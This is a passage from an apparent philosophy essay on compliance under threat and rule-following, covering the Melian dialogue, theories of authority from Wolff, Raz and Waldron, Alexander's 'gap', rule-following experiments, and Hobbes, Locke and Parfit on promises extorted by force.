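Hobbes thought that states relate to one another as people would without a government. In the dedication to his earlier book *De Cive*, quoted on the website Classics of Strategy, he wrote that under natural right, nothing that arises from the need for self-preservation is a vice. By that standard, a weak state has the right to submit to a strong one. Melos is the classic case of a weak state that refused to submit.

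In 416 BC the Athenians landed on Melos with 38 ships and more than 3,000 soldiers. The island was a Spartan colony that had stayed neutral in the war between Athens and Sparta until the Athenians plundered its land. Thucydides, in *The Peloponnesian War*, presents the negotiations as a dialogue. The Athenian envoys offered to let the Melians keep their territory if they became allies and paid tribute. The envoys refused to discuss justice, which they thought mattered only between equals, while "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". They told the Melians to think only about saving their city. They argued that the Melians would escape the worst by submitting, and that Athens would gain more than it could by destroying them. They rejected neutrality because Athens's other subjects would take it as a sign of Athenian weakness.

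The Melians replied that it would be cowardly to give up their freedom before trying everything else. The envoys answered that honour was at stake only in a contest between equals, and that fear of disgrace had led many people into disasters more disgraceful than surrender. The Melians said that luck sometimes favours the smaller side in war, and that they could keep hoping as long as they fought. The envoys answered that hope is for people who can survive losing. The Melians also trusted the gods to favour a just cause. They expected the Spartans to rescue them out of kinship and shame, and because Sparta's friends would stop trusting it if it abandoned a colony. The envoys thought the Spartans too cautious to cross to an island while Athens controlled the sea.

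These replies affect different parts of the formula. If submission is shameful, *k* is higher and perhaps *C* is lower, while luck, the gods and the Spartans affect *q*.

The Melians refused to surrender a freedom their city had enjoyed for seven hundred years. The Athenians built a wall around the city and besieged it. The defenders twice captured part of the Athenian lines, and the first time they brought in food. But reinforcements arrived from Athens, some people inside betrayed the city, and the Melians surrendered unconditionally. The Athenians killed all the grown men they captured, sold the women and children as slaves, and sent five hundred settlers there.

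The Melians' refusal may have been rational even though it failed, because a good bet can lose. James (2024), in *Indicting the Athenians in the Melian dialogue*, points out that the Athenians had themselves refused to submit to an apparently overwhelming Persian force, and were proud of it. If the Persians had won, people might now cite Athens as the city that should have given in. James also compares the Athenian envoys to a kidnapper who tells parents to pay him because children belong at home. A detective could give the parents the same advice without disgrace, but the kidnapper could return the child. This is a good reason to despise the envoys, but it did not improve the Melians' chances, and a friend of Melos might have given the same advice.

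Serafim (2026), in *Project Fear*, applies game theory to the dialogue, which means judging the Melians by their own preferences. If they valued independence at 100, destruction at 0, and submission, including its shame, at 5, they were right to fight if they had more than a 5 per cent chance of keeping their independence. If they valued submission at 60, they needed more than a 60 per cent chance. Serafim also describes a model by Dal Borgo in which submission is a gain for both sides, and destruction is worth 0 to Athens and −1 to Melos. With those payoffs the Melians needed good odds, but anyone who uses these payoffs has already assumed that the Athenians were right about what tribute was worth to Melos.

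The Melians ended by putting their trust in fortune and the Spartans, "and so we will try and save ourselves"; they did not claim that they would rather die than pay. If they meant it, their decision depended heavily on *q*, and their estimate of it looks poor. Serafim thinks they should have put the chance of a Spartan rescue close to zero, because Sparta had long avoided risky expeditions overseas. Thucydides mentions that in the winter of the siege the Spartans set out to invade Argos and turned back at the frontier because the sacrifices were unfavourable. The Athenians had good reason to carry out their threat, since their other subjects were watching.

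Ober and Perry (2014), in *Thucydides as a Prospect Theorist*, argue that Thucydides understood this kind of mistake. Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, describes how people make risky decisions. They tend to give small probabilities too much weight and often take excessive risks to avoid a likely loss. Serafim adds that the Athenians made this worse by ruling out any compromise. Surrender then looked like a certain loss, and hope made a negligible chance of rescue seem worth relying on. He prefers to call this a structured reaction to being cornered rather than irrationality. But a predictable reaction can still be a mistake, because someone who fights at odds of one in twenty because they feel like one in three is not serving her own preferences.

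The Melians' refusal may have been less reckless than it looks now. Athens found the siege harder than its envoys had implied. The envoys also spoke of ruin without saying that they would kill every man, so the Melians may have expected defeat to bring a heavier tribute, which would have given them grounds for a higher *D*. Still, on Thucydides' account, they seem to have made a bad bet, and bad luck explains little of what happened to them. Refusing would have been rational for people who found tribute almost as bad as death.

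### Whose survival counts

It isn't clear how many Melians were such people. The envoys spoke privately to the magistrates and a few others, whom they suspected of fearing that the people would be persuaded. Serafim calls this a principal–agent problem, meaning a conflict between a group and those who act for it. A magistrate might lose his position under Athenian rule, while a farmer might not much care who collected his taxes. Whoever betrayed the city presumably cared more about staying alive than about the council's policy. Anyone who uses the formula on behalf of other people therefore has to ask what *C* and *D* are worth to those people. Unlike a man who dies for his own honour, a council that fights for its honour also risks the lives of children who had no say.

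Survival is harder to apply as a reason for an organisation to comply, because an organisation can cease to exist without anyone dying. Hobbes observed that nobody can flog or imprison a corporate body, and that dissolving one amounts to capital punishment. The comparison is limited, because when a court dissolves a company, the staff look for other jobs and no one loses the life that Hobbes thought people could never give up the right to defend. He similarly thought that people set up the state for peace and protection, and owe it obedience only while it can protect them.

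An organisation's survival is valuable mainly because of what the organisation is for, so the strength of its claim to survive depends on whether others nearby could do the same work. If a lifeboat charity closed and a neighbouring station could cover the same water almost as well, sailors would lose little, so the charity would have little reason to accept a harmful rule in order to stay open. If the next lifeboat were a hundred miles away, the charity's survival would matter a great deal.

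I say "mainly" because closure has other costs.

 

Staff lose their wages, creditors may lose their money, and a crew that has trained together for years is hard to reassemble. People also value some institutions for their own sake, such as a monastery or a very old city. The Melians' seven hundred years of freedom may have been a reason of this kind, but it would be hard to argue for preserving an ordinary company on the same grounds.

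### "If we go, someone worse takes our place"

Leaders who want to keep an organisation going often argue that its replacement would do harm. Officials who serve bad governments say this, and the AI company Anthropic makes a related argument for building technology it considers dangerous. In the formula, they are claiming that *D* is negative. Suppose the editor expects the government to give her presses to a propagandist and rates that outcome at −50. The tipping point then rises from 0.6 to about 0.73, so she should comply even if she would probably survive refusing.

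She needs evidence for this claim because so much depends on it. The government might leave the presses unused. If a propagandist did take them over, the censor would control him too, so she has to compare his newspaper with her own censored one, and readers may hardly notice a difference. If he already publishes a newspaper in the town, she is keeping some readers from him but not keeping him out. She should also ask where her reporters would go, since they might improve his newspaper or start another. The best evidence would come from other towns where the government closed newspapers. It would show whether propagandists took over and whether the newspapers that complied were still any better a few years later.

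The Athenian envoys used a looser version of the argument when they told the Melians that anyone with Athens's power would behave as Athens did. Even if they were right, nobody else was about to invade Melos. What others would do in someone's position matters to *D* only if those others are likely to end up in that position.

We also have good reason to distrust people's judgement of their own importance. Hobbes thought people can't live together as peacefully as bees partly because very many of them believe they are wiser than the rest and better able to govern. An editor knows her own good intentions but has to guess at her rival's, and her salary depends on the newspaper staying open. Suppose there are five newspapers, and each would lose its place to one of the other four if it closed. All five editors may sincerely believe that their replacement would be worse, but at least one must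 be wrong, because the worst newspaper can only be replaced by one that is better or equally bad.

An editor who stays only to keep out someone worse should be willing to hand her presses to someone better. If she would resist that as fiercely as she resists closure, her main reason for wanting the newspaper to survive is something else.

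## Authority and following a rule one thinks mistaken

A gangster and a tax office can both give a shopkeeper a reason to pay by threatening to close her shop. The tax office also claims that she ought to pay because it has told her to. If that claim is right, she has what Hart calls an obligation. Wolff (1970), in *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, argued that no government can justify this claim. He defined authority as the right to command and to be obeyed, which a thief with a gun lacks. Governments at least seem to have this right, since people describe evading taxes, but not withholding money from a thief, as cheating.

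Wolff's argument goes roughly like this:

1. People can choose what to do and can reason about it, so they have a duty to take responsibility for their actions.
2. Taking responsibility means working out for oneself what one ought to do.
3. Obeying, in Wolff's sense, means letting someone else's decision replace one's own.
4. So nobody can obey without neglecting this duty, and no government has a right to obedience.

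Wolff's autonomous person can still learn from others, as a mathematician does by following a colleague's proof and seeing that it works, rather than by taking their word, as most of us must with an explorer. He can also comply with orders. If he is on a sinking ship and everyone else is obeying the captain, he will probably do the same, because confusion would get people killed. But he would also do so if the others were following a passenger's orders. Wolff thought people should treat their own country's laws like those of a country they visit on holiday, which they follow out of prudence and because order is valuable.

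Wolff's anarchist might therefore never break a law. Wolff's argument is weakest where it moves from a duty to work out what one ought to do to a duty never to let anyone else decide. He admits that he gives up some autonomy when he accepts whatever treatment his doctor prescribes, and that doing so is reasonable. But a patient who works out what she ought to do may conclude that she ought to let a surgeon decide. If she has checked his record, and would leave if he were clearly unfit to operate, she has hardly neglected her duty. Wolff's argument still supports a weaker conclusion, that people who claim authority have to show why others should stop deciding for themselves, and can't do so just by issuing an order.

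### Staying as a form of agreement

One old answer is that the person agreed to obey. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates is in prison awaiting execution in 399 BC, and his friend Crito offers to help him escape. Socrates imagines the laws of Athens objecting that any Athenian who dislikes the city once he has grown up may take his property and go wherever he likes. Someone who has seen how Athens works and stays, they say, has made an "implied contract" to obey. They add that Socrates made this agreement without haste, compulsion or deception, and had seventy years to reconsider it.

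Socrates complied with his sentence by staying in prison, and he died as a result. Unlike the newspaper editor who accepts a censor in order to survive, he needed a reason to obey that could outweigh survival.

Hume, in *Of the Original Contract*, doubted that staying gives such a reason. He argued that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no real choice about leaving. We might as well say that a man who was carried onto a ship while asleep consents to the captain's rule by staying aboard, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea and drowning. Hume also thought it absurd to infer that people have chosen their allegiance when they believe they owe it by birth.

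This does not help people who could easily have left, or who need never have come. A foreign firm that reads a country's licensing rules and then decides to sell radios there has agreed to them in a way the sleeping man has not. But even real agreement has limits. Alexander (1991), in *The Gap*, points out that a promise to commit murder, or even to steal a dime, gives nobody a reason to do it, since otherwise people could make such acts duties by promising them to enough others. He describes a view on which promises create moral reasons only in matters that were morally indifferent beforehand. That seems too strict, because someone who has promised to help a friend move house should probably go even if she could do slightly more good elsewhere. Still, the firm's agreement could oblige it to file its reports on time without obliging it to sell a radio it knows to be dangerous.

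### Raz's service conception

Joseph Raz tried to justify authority by what it does for the people who follow it, whether or not they have agreed to it. Suppose a guide leading a roped party up a mountain orders everyone to turn back, but one climber thinks the weather will hold.

Raz held that an authority should base its directives on dependent reasons, meaning reasons that already apply to the people it directs. A mountain guide, for example, should base his instructions on the climber's wish to reach the summit and survive, and on what the climber owes to the others on the rope, rather than on his own convenience. Dependent reasons need not be selfish. An army commander should consider the defence of the country, which is also a reason for his soldiers, even when his orders put them in danger. Similarly, a regulator could properly order a company to stop selling a dangerous medicine,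 even if this would ruin the company, provided the company already had strong enough reason not to sell it.

According to Raz's normal justification thesis, the guide has authority over the climber if she is likely to act better on the reasons that apply to her by accepting his orders as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. The guide may therefore have authority over a beginner but not over someone who knows the mountain better than he does. Raz accepted that an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs. To claim the same exemption, the drug company's managers would have to show that their scientists judge the company's own products more reliably than the regulator does.

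If the guide has authority, his order gives the climber a pre-emptive reason, which replaces her own assessment of the weather instead of adding to it. In *Challenging Authority*, Hurd explains this by comparing commands with advice and requests. Someone who advises a friend to take an umbrella gives her evidence that it will rain. Someone who requests that she take it gives her a new reason, which she can weigh against her others. A mother who orders her son to take his umbrella wants him to do it without weighing the reasons for and against.

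Raz thought it could be rational for a climber to stop when her guide orders her to, even if she disagrees. The guide has already taken the clouds into account, so if she adds his order to her own view of the clouds, she counts them twice. If she follows him only when she agrees, she will do no better than without a guide. Hoeft (2025) observes that when little is at stake, legal norms can simplify decisions instead of giving people another thing to consider.

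Some critics think that Raz himself counts reasons twice. Fives (2023), in *On the Pluralist Critique of Authority*, reports George Klosko's argument that people should refrain from theft because it is wrong, and that the law against it adds no further moral reason. Fives replies that the reason not to drive dangerously does not single out 50 miles per hour as the speed limit, but that drivers have a reason to keep to that limit once a legitimate government has chosen it. This reply works best for details that morality leaves open. It is less helpful when an order rests on a disputed fact, such as whether a medicine is dangerous.

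Hurd's own, more basic objection is that if being rational means acting on the balance of reasons, nobody can rationally follow an order that goes against that balance. She asks why a driver would wait at a red light at two in the morning, on an empty road with perfect visibility. In her view, the law can have at most the authority of good advice, which gives people evidence about what they ought to do. A red light is poor evidence of traffic for a driver who can see that the road is empty.

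Raz allowed people to disregard clear mistakes, which he distinguished from large ones. If someone adds up a long column of whole numbers and one fraction and gets a whole number, anyone can see at once that the total is wrong, though it may be only slightly wrong. An error of thousands may go unnoticed until someone redoes the sum. Almeida Ribeiro (2018), in *Between Legality and Anarchy*, asks what makes a mistake clear and why only clear mistakes should count. The example suggests that a mistake is clear when people can spot it without redoing the work. The climber can notice in this way that the guide is reading yesterday's forecast. To find his subtler mistakes, she would have to assess everything herself, and she might be the one who gets it wrong.

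### One decision for people who disagree

Raz's argument does not apply to someone who really does know better than the authority. Jeremy Waldron offered an argument that applies regardless of who knows better. As Almeida Ribeiro summarises it, free and equal people who disagree reasonably and persistently about justice have good reason to defer to a democratic lawmaker.

Suppose a town votes to build a flood wall upstream. One resident voted for the downstream site, and she is right that it is better. She still has a reason to help build the upstream wall, because half a wall in each place won't keep out any water. Her belief that the result is unfair is hardly a good reason to ignore the vote, since the town voted because people disagreed about what was fair.

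A dictator could also have picked the site for the flood wall. Alexander cites Hurd's point that an objectionable law may carry no more weight when a democracy enacts it than when a dictator imposes it. If all that matters is having one decision, the resident should follow anyone whose decision the others will follow, as the passenger on Wolff's sinking ship does. Waldron's defenders can reply that a vote gives everyone's judgement equal weight, which a dictator's order does not. This seems to matter, though it will not satisfy a minority that loses every vote. The argument is also weaker when people could each go their own way, as in choosing what to read, than when a town needs a single decision, as with the flood wall.

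Some shared decisions are worse than having none. Alexander (2026), in *A Wonderful Professional Relationship Surpassed Only by a Personal One*, recalls the articles he wrote with the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. They argued that officials should generally accept the US Supreme Court's reading of the Constitution, even if they think it mistaken, because settling the matter is valuable. But they thought Abraham Lincoln may have had a stronger reason to reject *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), in which the Court excluded Black people from citizenship and protected slavery. They also held that the Court, from its own perspective, was right to demand his obedience.

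### The gap

Alexander uses the term "the gap" for the difference between what we have reason to make a rule require and what a person under the rule has reason to do.

*Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer 1991) gives the example of a minimum driving age of sixteen. The purpose is to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but some fifteen-year-olds would drive responsibly and some adults don't. If the law instead allowed all and only responsible people to drive, many irresponsible people would think it allowed them to drive, so lawmakers do better to choose an age. Suppose a fifteen-year-old who drives well is alone on a farm with her badly injured father and cannot call an ambulance. She should drive him to hospital. But if many teenagers would mistake ordinary situations for emergencies, the lawmakers may be right not to make an exception for emergencies, and perhaps even right to have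 her punished.

Alexander thinks the gap exists because people make mistakes. Lawmakers make them too, but they may know more than the people who follow their rules, or may decide in better conditions. In *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026) suggest a different reason for blunt rules: they help societies manage uncertainty about who is failing to cooperate. For example, it may be hard to tell whether a neighbour who misses his turn to repair the flood wall has a genuine excuse.

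Schauer called the same problem the asymmetry of authority. He also described two ways of treating rules that might seem to solve it.

In rule-sensitive particularism, people judge each case on its merits but count the value of having the rule among those merits. The girl on the farm would consider both her father's injuries and the risk that other teenagers will copy her. Alexander agrees that a rational person should treat rules this way. But lawmakers cannot write this approach into the rule, because a law against driving under sixteen "unless the reasons for following this law are outweighed" would leave everyone to judge for themselves, which the law was meant to prevent. According to Almeida Ribeiro, Alexander also thinks that the approach works only if most other people follow rules more rigidly. If everyone judged each case separately, rules would coordinate people less well, so people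 would have less reason to follow them and would break them more often, until the rules had no effect.

Schauer offered presumptive positivism as a description of how American judges behave. It gives every recognised rule some extra weight that the decision-maker can't adjust to suit the case. A judge follows the rule unless a quick look reveals a very strong reason not to. Suppose the reasons for following a rule, including its value as a rule, have a strength of 10, the reasons for breaking it have a strength of 12, and the presumption requires a margin of 5. The judge will follow the rule, but Alexander objects that the reasons for breaking it are still stronger by 2. A smaller margin would produce fewer of these cases but leave more room for bad judgement.

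Penalties might give people a reason to follow a rule they think mistaken. Schauer suggested punishing people very severely, but only if they turn out to have been wrong to break the rule. Alexander replies that too many people might still take the chance, and that officials would find it hard to punish an honest mistake. Sherwin (2016), in *The Importance of 'The Gap'*, accepts that a credible penalty might close the gap by changing a person's reasons, but points out that officials would have to be willing to punish people who may have been justified. The reason to comply would then come from the threat, as it does with a robber's demand.

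### When a rule seems wrong

How often a rule is mistaken matters less than how well people can tell when it is. Suppose a hospital forbids nurses to give a certain painkiller to patients over eighty. Out of every 100 such patients in pain, 10 would be better off with the drug. Nurses who judge for themselves consider 20 to be exceptions, but they are right about only 5.

| Patients | Number | Nurse follows the rule | Nurse judges for herself |
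|---|---|---|---|
| Rule right, nurse sees no exception | 75 | Right | Right |
| Rule right, nurse sees an exception | 15 | Right | Wrong |
| Rule wrong, nurse sees an exception | 5 | Wrong | Right |
| Rule wrong, nurse sees no exception | 5 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Total errors | | 10 | 20 |

The nurses correct 5 of the rule's mistakes but add 15 of their own. In general, if they think they see *F* exceptions and are right about *h* of them, they make *F* − *h* mistakes by breaking the rule and 10 − *h* by following it. The total is below the rule's 10 only if *h* is more than half of *F*. So if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, people should judge for themselves only if they are right about more than half the exceptions they think they see.

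*Why You Should Be A Law-Abiding Anarchist (Except When You Shouldn't)* (Hurd, 2005) objects that if breaking a rule is right today, it does not matter that a person might break it wrongly on another day. But the nurse's record also bears on whether breaking the rule is right today. If all she knows is that this patient seems to be an exception, the chance that he is one is 5 in 20, or a quarter. Following the rule is therefore the better bet for this patient, not just a good policy over her career.

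The answer can change if she has other evidence, such as a record that the patient took the same drug last year without harm. Suppose such records exist for 80 per cent of the patients who should get the drug and 20 per cent of those who should not, whether or not a nurse would have picked them out. Of the 20 patients who seem to be exceptions, 4 of the 5 real ones will have such a record, and so will 3 of the other 15. The chance that this patient is a real exception is now 4 in 7, so giving him the drug is the better bet. The evidence has to be independent of whatever made him seem an exception, so his records add nothing if she was already relying on them.

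She should also consider how bad each mistake would be. If there is a one in four chance that the rule is wrong here, breaking it is the better choice when wrongly following it would do more than three times as much harm as wrongly breaking it. If she has time, she can ask a doctor instead of guessing.

These figures also affect how much someone should risk to resist a rule. Suppose the drug company's objections to the regulator's decisions are right as often as the nurses' exceptions. The company values continuing to sell the medicine at 100 if it is safe and at −100 if it is dangerous. Then *R*, the value of continuing unconstrained, is 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × (−100), or −50. The company should withdraw the medicine even if it would certainly survive refusing. Trial results that the regulator has not seen could change this conclusion, but the company should normally start by sending them to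 the regulator.

### Tying oneself to a rule

A nurse may know that she is usually wrong about when to make exceptions to a hospital's rule and still feel sure about the patient in front of her. The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro argued that someone who commits to a rule may be unable to break it rationally. As Sherwin (2014) reconstructs his argument in *Legality and Rationality*, people can act rationally only for a reason. Someone who commits to a plan uses up the reasons she considered when adopting it and replaces them with a reason to carry it out, so she can't rationally abandon the plan because of the old reasons. But it is hard to see how a commitment could use up a reason, since the patient's pain is as much a reason to relieve it after the nurse decides to follow the rule as it was before.

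Shapiro also compared rule-followers to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Similarly, a person under an authority might repress her awareness of the reasons for disobeying, or feel too guilty to act on them. Hurd replies that Ulysses needed real ropes because he couldn't bind himself by willpower. She prefers to change her circumstances, for example by letting other people drive so that she can't second-guess the red lights. Even if people could bind themselves mentally, she would rather her children made their own mistakes than learned to repress their judgement.

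Hurd still expects her anarchist to follow most laws. The anarchist may be wrong about what morality requires, and others may copy her when they shouldn't, which is why parents avoid jaywalking in front of their children. People also rely on one another to follow rules, and they use rules to coordinate. Hurd counts democracy and treating like cases alike as further reasons to comply. But if the reasons for breaking a rule are still stronger, she thinks there is nothing wrong with breaking it.

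Sherwin considers a more promising defence, based on Michael Bratman's theory of planning. Bratman argued that it is often rational for people with limited time to act on an earlier intention without reconsidering it, provided that their habits about when to reconsider serve them well in the long run. On this view, a nurse who had good reasons for deciding to follow the rule could rationally follow it without reconsidering that decision.

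Sherwin objects that the nurse might have to ignore evidence to do this. Sherwin cites W.K. Clifford's story of a shipowner who talked himself out of his doubts about an old ship and sent it to sea, where it sank with its passengers. If the nurse has evidence that her patient is an exception, she should believe, more accurately, that the rule works well except in cases like this one. It may be rational in practice for her to follow the rule without thinking, but not to avoid that belief. Sherwin concludes that the gap remains.

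But the nurse's evidence includes her own track record. If only one in four of the exceptions she thinks she sees is real, she should believe that this patient probably isn't one, and she can follow the rule without suppressing her own judgment. Sherwin's conflict remains when the evidence still favours an exception after the nurse has allowed for her own mistakes, as it does once she has found the record from last year. Even then, the hospital may be right to insist on its rule, because nurses who wrongly thought they had such evidence would also break it.

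Almeida Ribeiro also thinks the gap is real but manageable, because we have reason to defer to legislators only as far as they are legitimate and expert, and they usually have ordinary cases in mind. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), where a man had killed his grandfather to inherit under his will, the New York court was entitled to ask whether the legislature's rules on wills deserved deference in such a case. In 2026 Alexander still described the gap as ineliminable. It has become the problem most closely associated with him, and a book of essays on his influence includes a chapter on it, *Larry Alexander and "the Gap"* (Katz and Sandroni 2018).

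### What people do when a rule costs them money

All these writers worry about how people will treat rules if they judge for themselves. In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) tested whether people comply when they have almost no reason to, in experiments with 14,034 participants, most of them American online workers. In the main task, participants moved a circle across a screen to a red traffic light and then to a finish line. They started with 20 units of money, worth a dollar, and lost one unit every second. The light turned green after 12 seconds. The instructions stated that the rule was to wait for green, but also made clear that participants would earn most by moving as fast as possible. Participants acted alone and anonymously, and going early brought no punishment and affected no one else.

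Seventy per cent waited. Among participants who first had to answer questions about how much they would earn by waiting or going early, 58 per cent waited. By waiting, people gave up about half of what they could have earned. The result did not depend on the traffic light, since 60 per cent also waited when the rule was instead to stay in a grey area until a cross disappeared.

The researchers then asked people what they would do if different numbers of others followed the rule. About 23 per cent would always follow it. Overall, 36 per cent would wait if hardly anyone else did, and 60 per cent if nearly everyone did. In another experiment, participants repeated the task, and some saw the recorded moves of up to six other people. Of those who saw nobody else, 77 per cent waited, compared with 55 per cent of those who saw six people all go through the red light. *Group Identity and Peer Effects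 in Rule-Following* (Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues, 2025) also found that people break a rule more often after seeing others break it. This supports Hurd's argument about setting an example.

Consequences made a smaller difference than one might expect:

| What happened if a participant went early | Share who waited |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 55% |
| A charity lost a $1 donation | 61% |
| The charity lost $1, and the participant had a 10% chance of losing all earnings from the task | 62% |
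| The charity lost $1, and the participant had a 90% chance of losing all earnings from the task | 78% |

When the chance of losing everything was 90 per cent, someone who cared only about money would normally have waited, but more than a fifth of participants did not wait.

The researchers ran these experiments between 2014 and 2018 without publicly registering their plans in advance. They acknowledge that the task also rewards patience and that people may have waited because an experimenter told them to. They reply that rules by their nature demand certain behaviour, so following such an instruction is part of what they wanted to study.

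The experiments help explain why people comply, but they do not show that complying is rational. Hurd predicted that people would keep giving rules too much authority whatever philosophers said, and she could take these results as confirmation. But if most rules have a purpose that their followers can't see, a habit of following rules may serve people well, even though it costs some of them fifty cents in an experiment. The same habit would lead them to follow harmful rules, as Gächter and colleagues note. To find out whether people defer rationally, researchers would need to vary how often a rule gives the right answer and test whether people follow more reliable rules more often and break them in the right cases.

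## Keeping an agreement made under threat once the threat has passed

A bandit captures a traveller in a country without courts or police. The traveller promises to send a ransom if the bandit spares him, and the bandit lets him go. Once the traveller is safely home, paying will not help him survive. Any reason he still has to pay must come from the promise itself or from something he would gain by keeping it.

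Hobbes thought the traveller has to pay, because the ransom is an ordinary contract in which one man receives his life and the other receives money or service. He thought the same about prisoners of war whose captors trust them to send a ransom, and about a weak prince who accepts a bad peace because he fears a stronger prince. He thought that even under a government, someone who promises a thief money for his freedom owes it until the law releases him. His general rule was that if a person may lawfully do something, he may also bind himself to do it out of fear, and may not then break his word.

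This rule does not cover every promise. The traveller can't bind himself to do something unlawful, or to stand still if the bandit comes back to kill him. If he had already given someone else the right to the same money, his later promise to the bandit is void. A new danger can also release someone from a promise, so the weak prince may go back to war if a just cause of fear arises after the treaty. The danger must be new because something that did not stop a person from promising can't excuse him from performing. In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, the next chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes used similar reasoning against people who thought they need not keep faith with heretics. He argued that if a man's faults are bad enough to cancel an agreement with him, they were already reason enough not to make it. The traveller therefore can't break his promise on the grounds that the other man is a bandit,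 since he knew that when he promised.

It also matters that the bandit has already done his part. Hobbes thought that where there is no government, an agreement under which both sides will perform later becomes void as soon as either has reasonable grounds to suspect the other won't perform. The traveller can't use this excuse, since the bandit has already freed him.

### Whether force can create an obligation

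Hobbes argued that a promise made from fear is voluntary, like a captain's decision to throw his cargo overboard to save his ship. He also argued that if captives did not have to pay the ransom they promised, captors would kill them instead of trusting them, and enemies could never make peace. He thought that if fear cancelled promises, no existing government would be legitimate and nobody would have a duty to obey.

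None of these arguments is conclusive. A man who agrees to pay to avoid a beating also acts voluntarily in this sense, yet his consent is not valid. The point about governments holds only if obedience must rest on a promise, and Raz and Waldron both offered other grounds for obedience. The argument from consequences is stronger, since captives benefit if captors can trust them. But it supports a general practice of paying ransoms, which also makes taking captives more profitable, and it doesn't explain why this traveller would wrong this bandit by keeping the money.

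John Locke, in his *Second Treatise of Government*, argued that promises extorted by force without right "bind not at all". He thought a conqueror in an unjust war gains no better title than a robber who holds a dagger to a man's throat until he signs away his estate. Someone who takes a horse by force ought to return it, and if he doesn't, the owner may retake it. Similarly, someone who extorts a promise ought to release the victim from it, and if he doesn't, the victim may decide whether to keep it. Locke held this view even though he wrote in the same chapter that promises bind even God.

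Hobbes and Locke disagree about what the bandit gave the traveller. Under Hobbes's right of nature, the bandit could have killed the traveller without injustice, so sparing him was a benefit. Locke thought the traveller already had a right to his life, in which case the bandit sold him something that was already the traveller's, like a corrupt pharmacist who charges for free medicine. Locke seems right about the bandit, since few people would think that a kidnapper has a grievance against a victim who escapes without paying.

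But Locke's exemption applies only to force used without right. If a judge spares a drunk driver from prison because he promises to stay sober, the driver can't drop the promise on the grounds that he was afraid of prison. On Locke's view, a weak state that signs a treaty to save itself isn't bound by it if the strong state attacked unjustly. But states seldom agree about whether an attack was unjust, and the strong state will usually blame the weak one for starting the conflict.

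### Hobbes's answer to the Fool

Even if the traveller owes the bandit the money, he may ask what he gains by paying it. Hobbes gives this question to a character he calls the Fool. The Fool accepts that people make agreements and that others call it unjust to break them. He asks why it would be unreasonable to break one whenever he would benefit, particularly if he would gain enough, for example by taking a kingdom, that no one could punish him.

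Hobbes replied that we should judge an action by what the person could have foreseen, so a broken promise that happens to turn out well may still have been foolish. He then argued that nobody in a state of war can protect himself without allies. A man who breaks his word shows that he thinks it reasonable to do so. He can then find and keep allies only if they misjudge him, and he can't reasonably stake his safety on that.

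This reply is weaker against someone who defaults in secret. The traveller could claim the money was lost on the way. Suppose defaulting saves him 10, but being found out would lose him allies he values at 60. Defaulting is then worthwhile if the chance of discovery is below one in six. If losing his allies would mean death, and he values his life at 100, the chance would have to be below one in ten. Hobbes is right that the stakes are high, but people do estimate their chances of fooling others, sometimes correctly.

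A man's allies might not mind, either, if he breaks a promise to a bandit but pays what he owes them. They have reason to shun him only if breaking that promise is evidence of how he would treat them. Hobbes's answer therefore applies better to a state whose allies watch whether it keeps its treaties than to a private traveller who will never see the bandit again.

### Why the promise matters before the release

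The bandit can also work out that the traveller will have little reason to pay once he is home. If the bandit expects him not to pay, he has no reason to let the traveller go, so the promise does not secure the traveller's release.

The same problem can arise without any threat. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a man whose car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver and promises her a large reward if she takes him home, where his money is. He never does what he believes will be worse for him, and he can't lie convincingly. He knows that once he is home, paying her would be worse for him than not paying. The driver can tell that he won't pay, so she leaves him there for the night.

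Parfit argues that the man cannot simply decide to keep his promise, even though deciding this would get him home, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. The man would have been better off if he had been trustworthy, meaning disposed to keep his promises even when doing so would be worse for him.

The driver has a much better moral claim to the reward than the bandit has to his ransom. But the hitchhiker and the traveller both need someone else to predict that they will pay. Suppose the traveller values his life at 100 and the ransom would cost him 10. The bandit predicts correctly with probability *a*, whether his captive would pay or default, and he kills anyone he expects to default.

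| Traveller's disposition | Bandit predicts correctly | Bandit predicts wrongly | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| To pay | Goes free and pays: 90 | Dies: 0 | 90*a* |
| To default | Dies: 0 | Goes free and keeps the money: 100 | 100(1 − *a*) |

A traveller disposed to pay does better if 90*a* is greater than 100(1 − *a*), that is, if *a* exceeds 100/190, or about 0.53, which is only slightly better than chance. The threshold rises with the ransom, to about 0.67 for a ransom of 50 and 0.91 for a ransom of 90.

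This assumes that the bandit is equally good at recognising both kinds of traveller. If he isn't, the comparison depends on how often he frees each kind. With a ransom of 10, he has to free payers at least 1.11 times as often as defaulters for the disposition to pay to be worth having. A bandit who fears the authorities might release almost everyone, say 95 per cent of payers and 90 per cent of defaulters. Payers would then expect 85.5 and defaulters 90, so travellers would have little reason to be honest.

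These figures all compare dispositions before the traveller is released. Afterwards he has 100 if he keeps the money and 90 if he pays, and the bandit's prediction can no longer affect whether he goes free. Parfit thought that a useful disposition can therefore lead to irrational acts. In another of his examples, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane and begs the robber to shoot them. Since threats no longer work on him, the robber can only flee. The man was rational to take the drug, even though everything he says and does under its influence is irrational.

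Some people argue that if self-interest gives us reason to believe that keeping costly promises is rational, this supports the belief. Parfit replies that if the self-interest theory is true, the belief is false, because on that theory it is irrational to do what one expects to be worse for oneself. If the theory is false, he argues, it can't support anything.

The drugged man is a clear counterexample to the claim that any act is rational if it comes from a disposition it was rational to acquire, though he is not much like someone who pays a ransom calmly and can explain why. Anyone who wants to show that the traveller should pay therefore needs a narrower principle.

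### Constrained maximization

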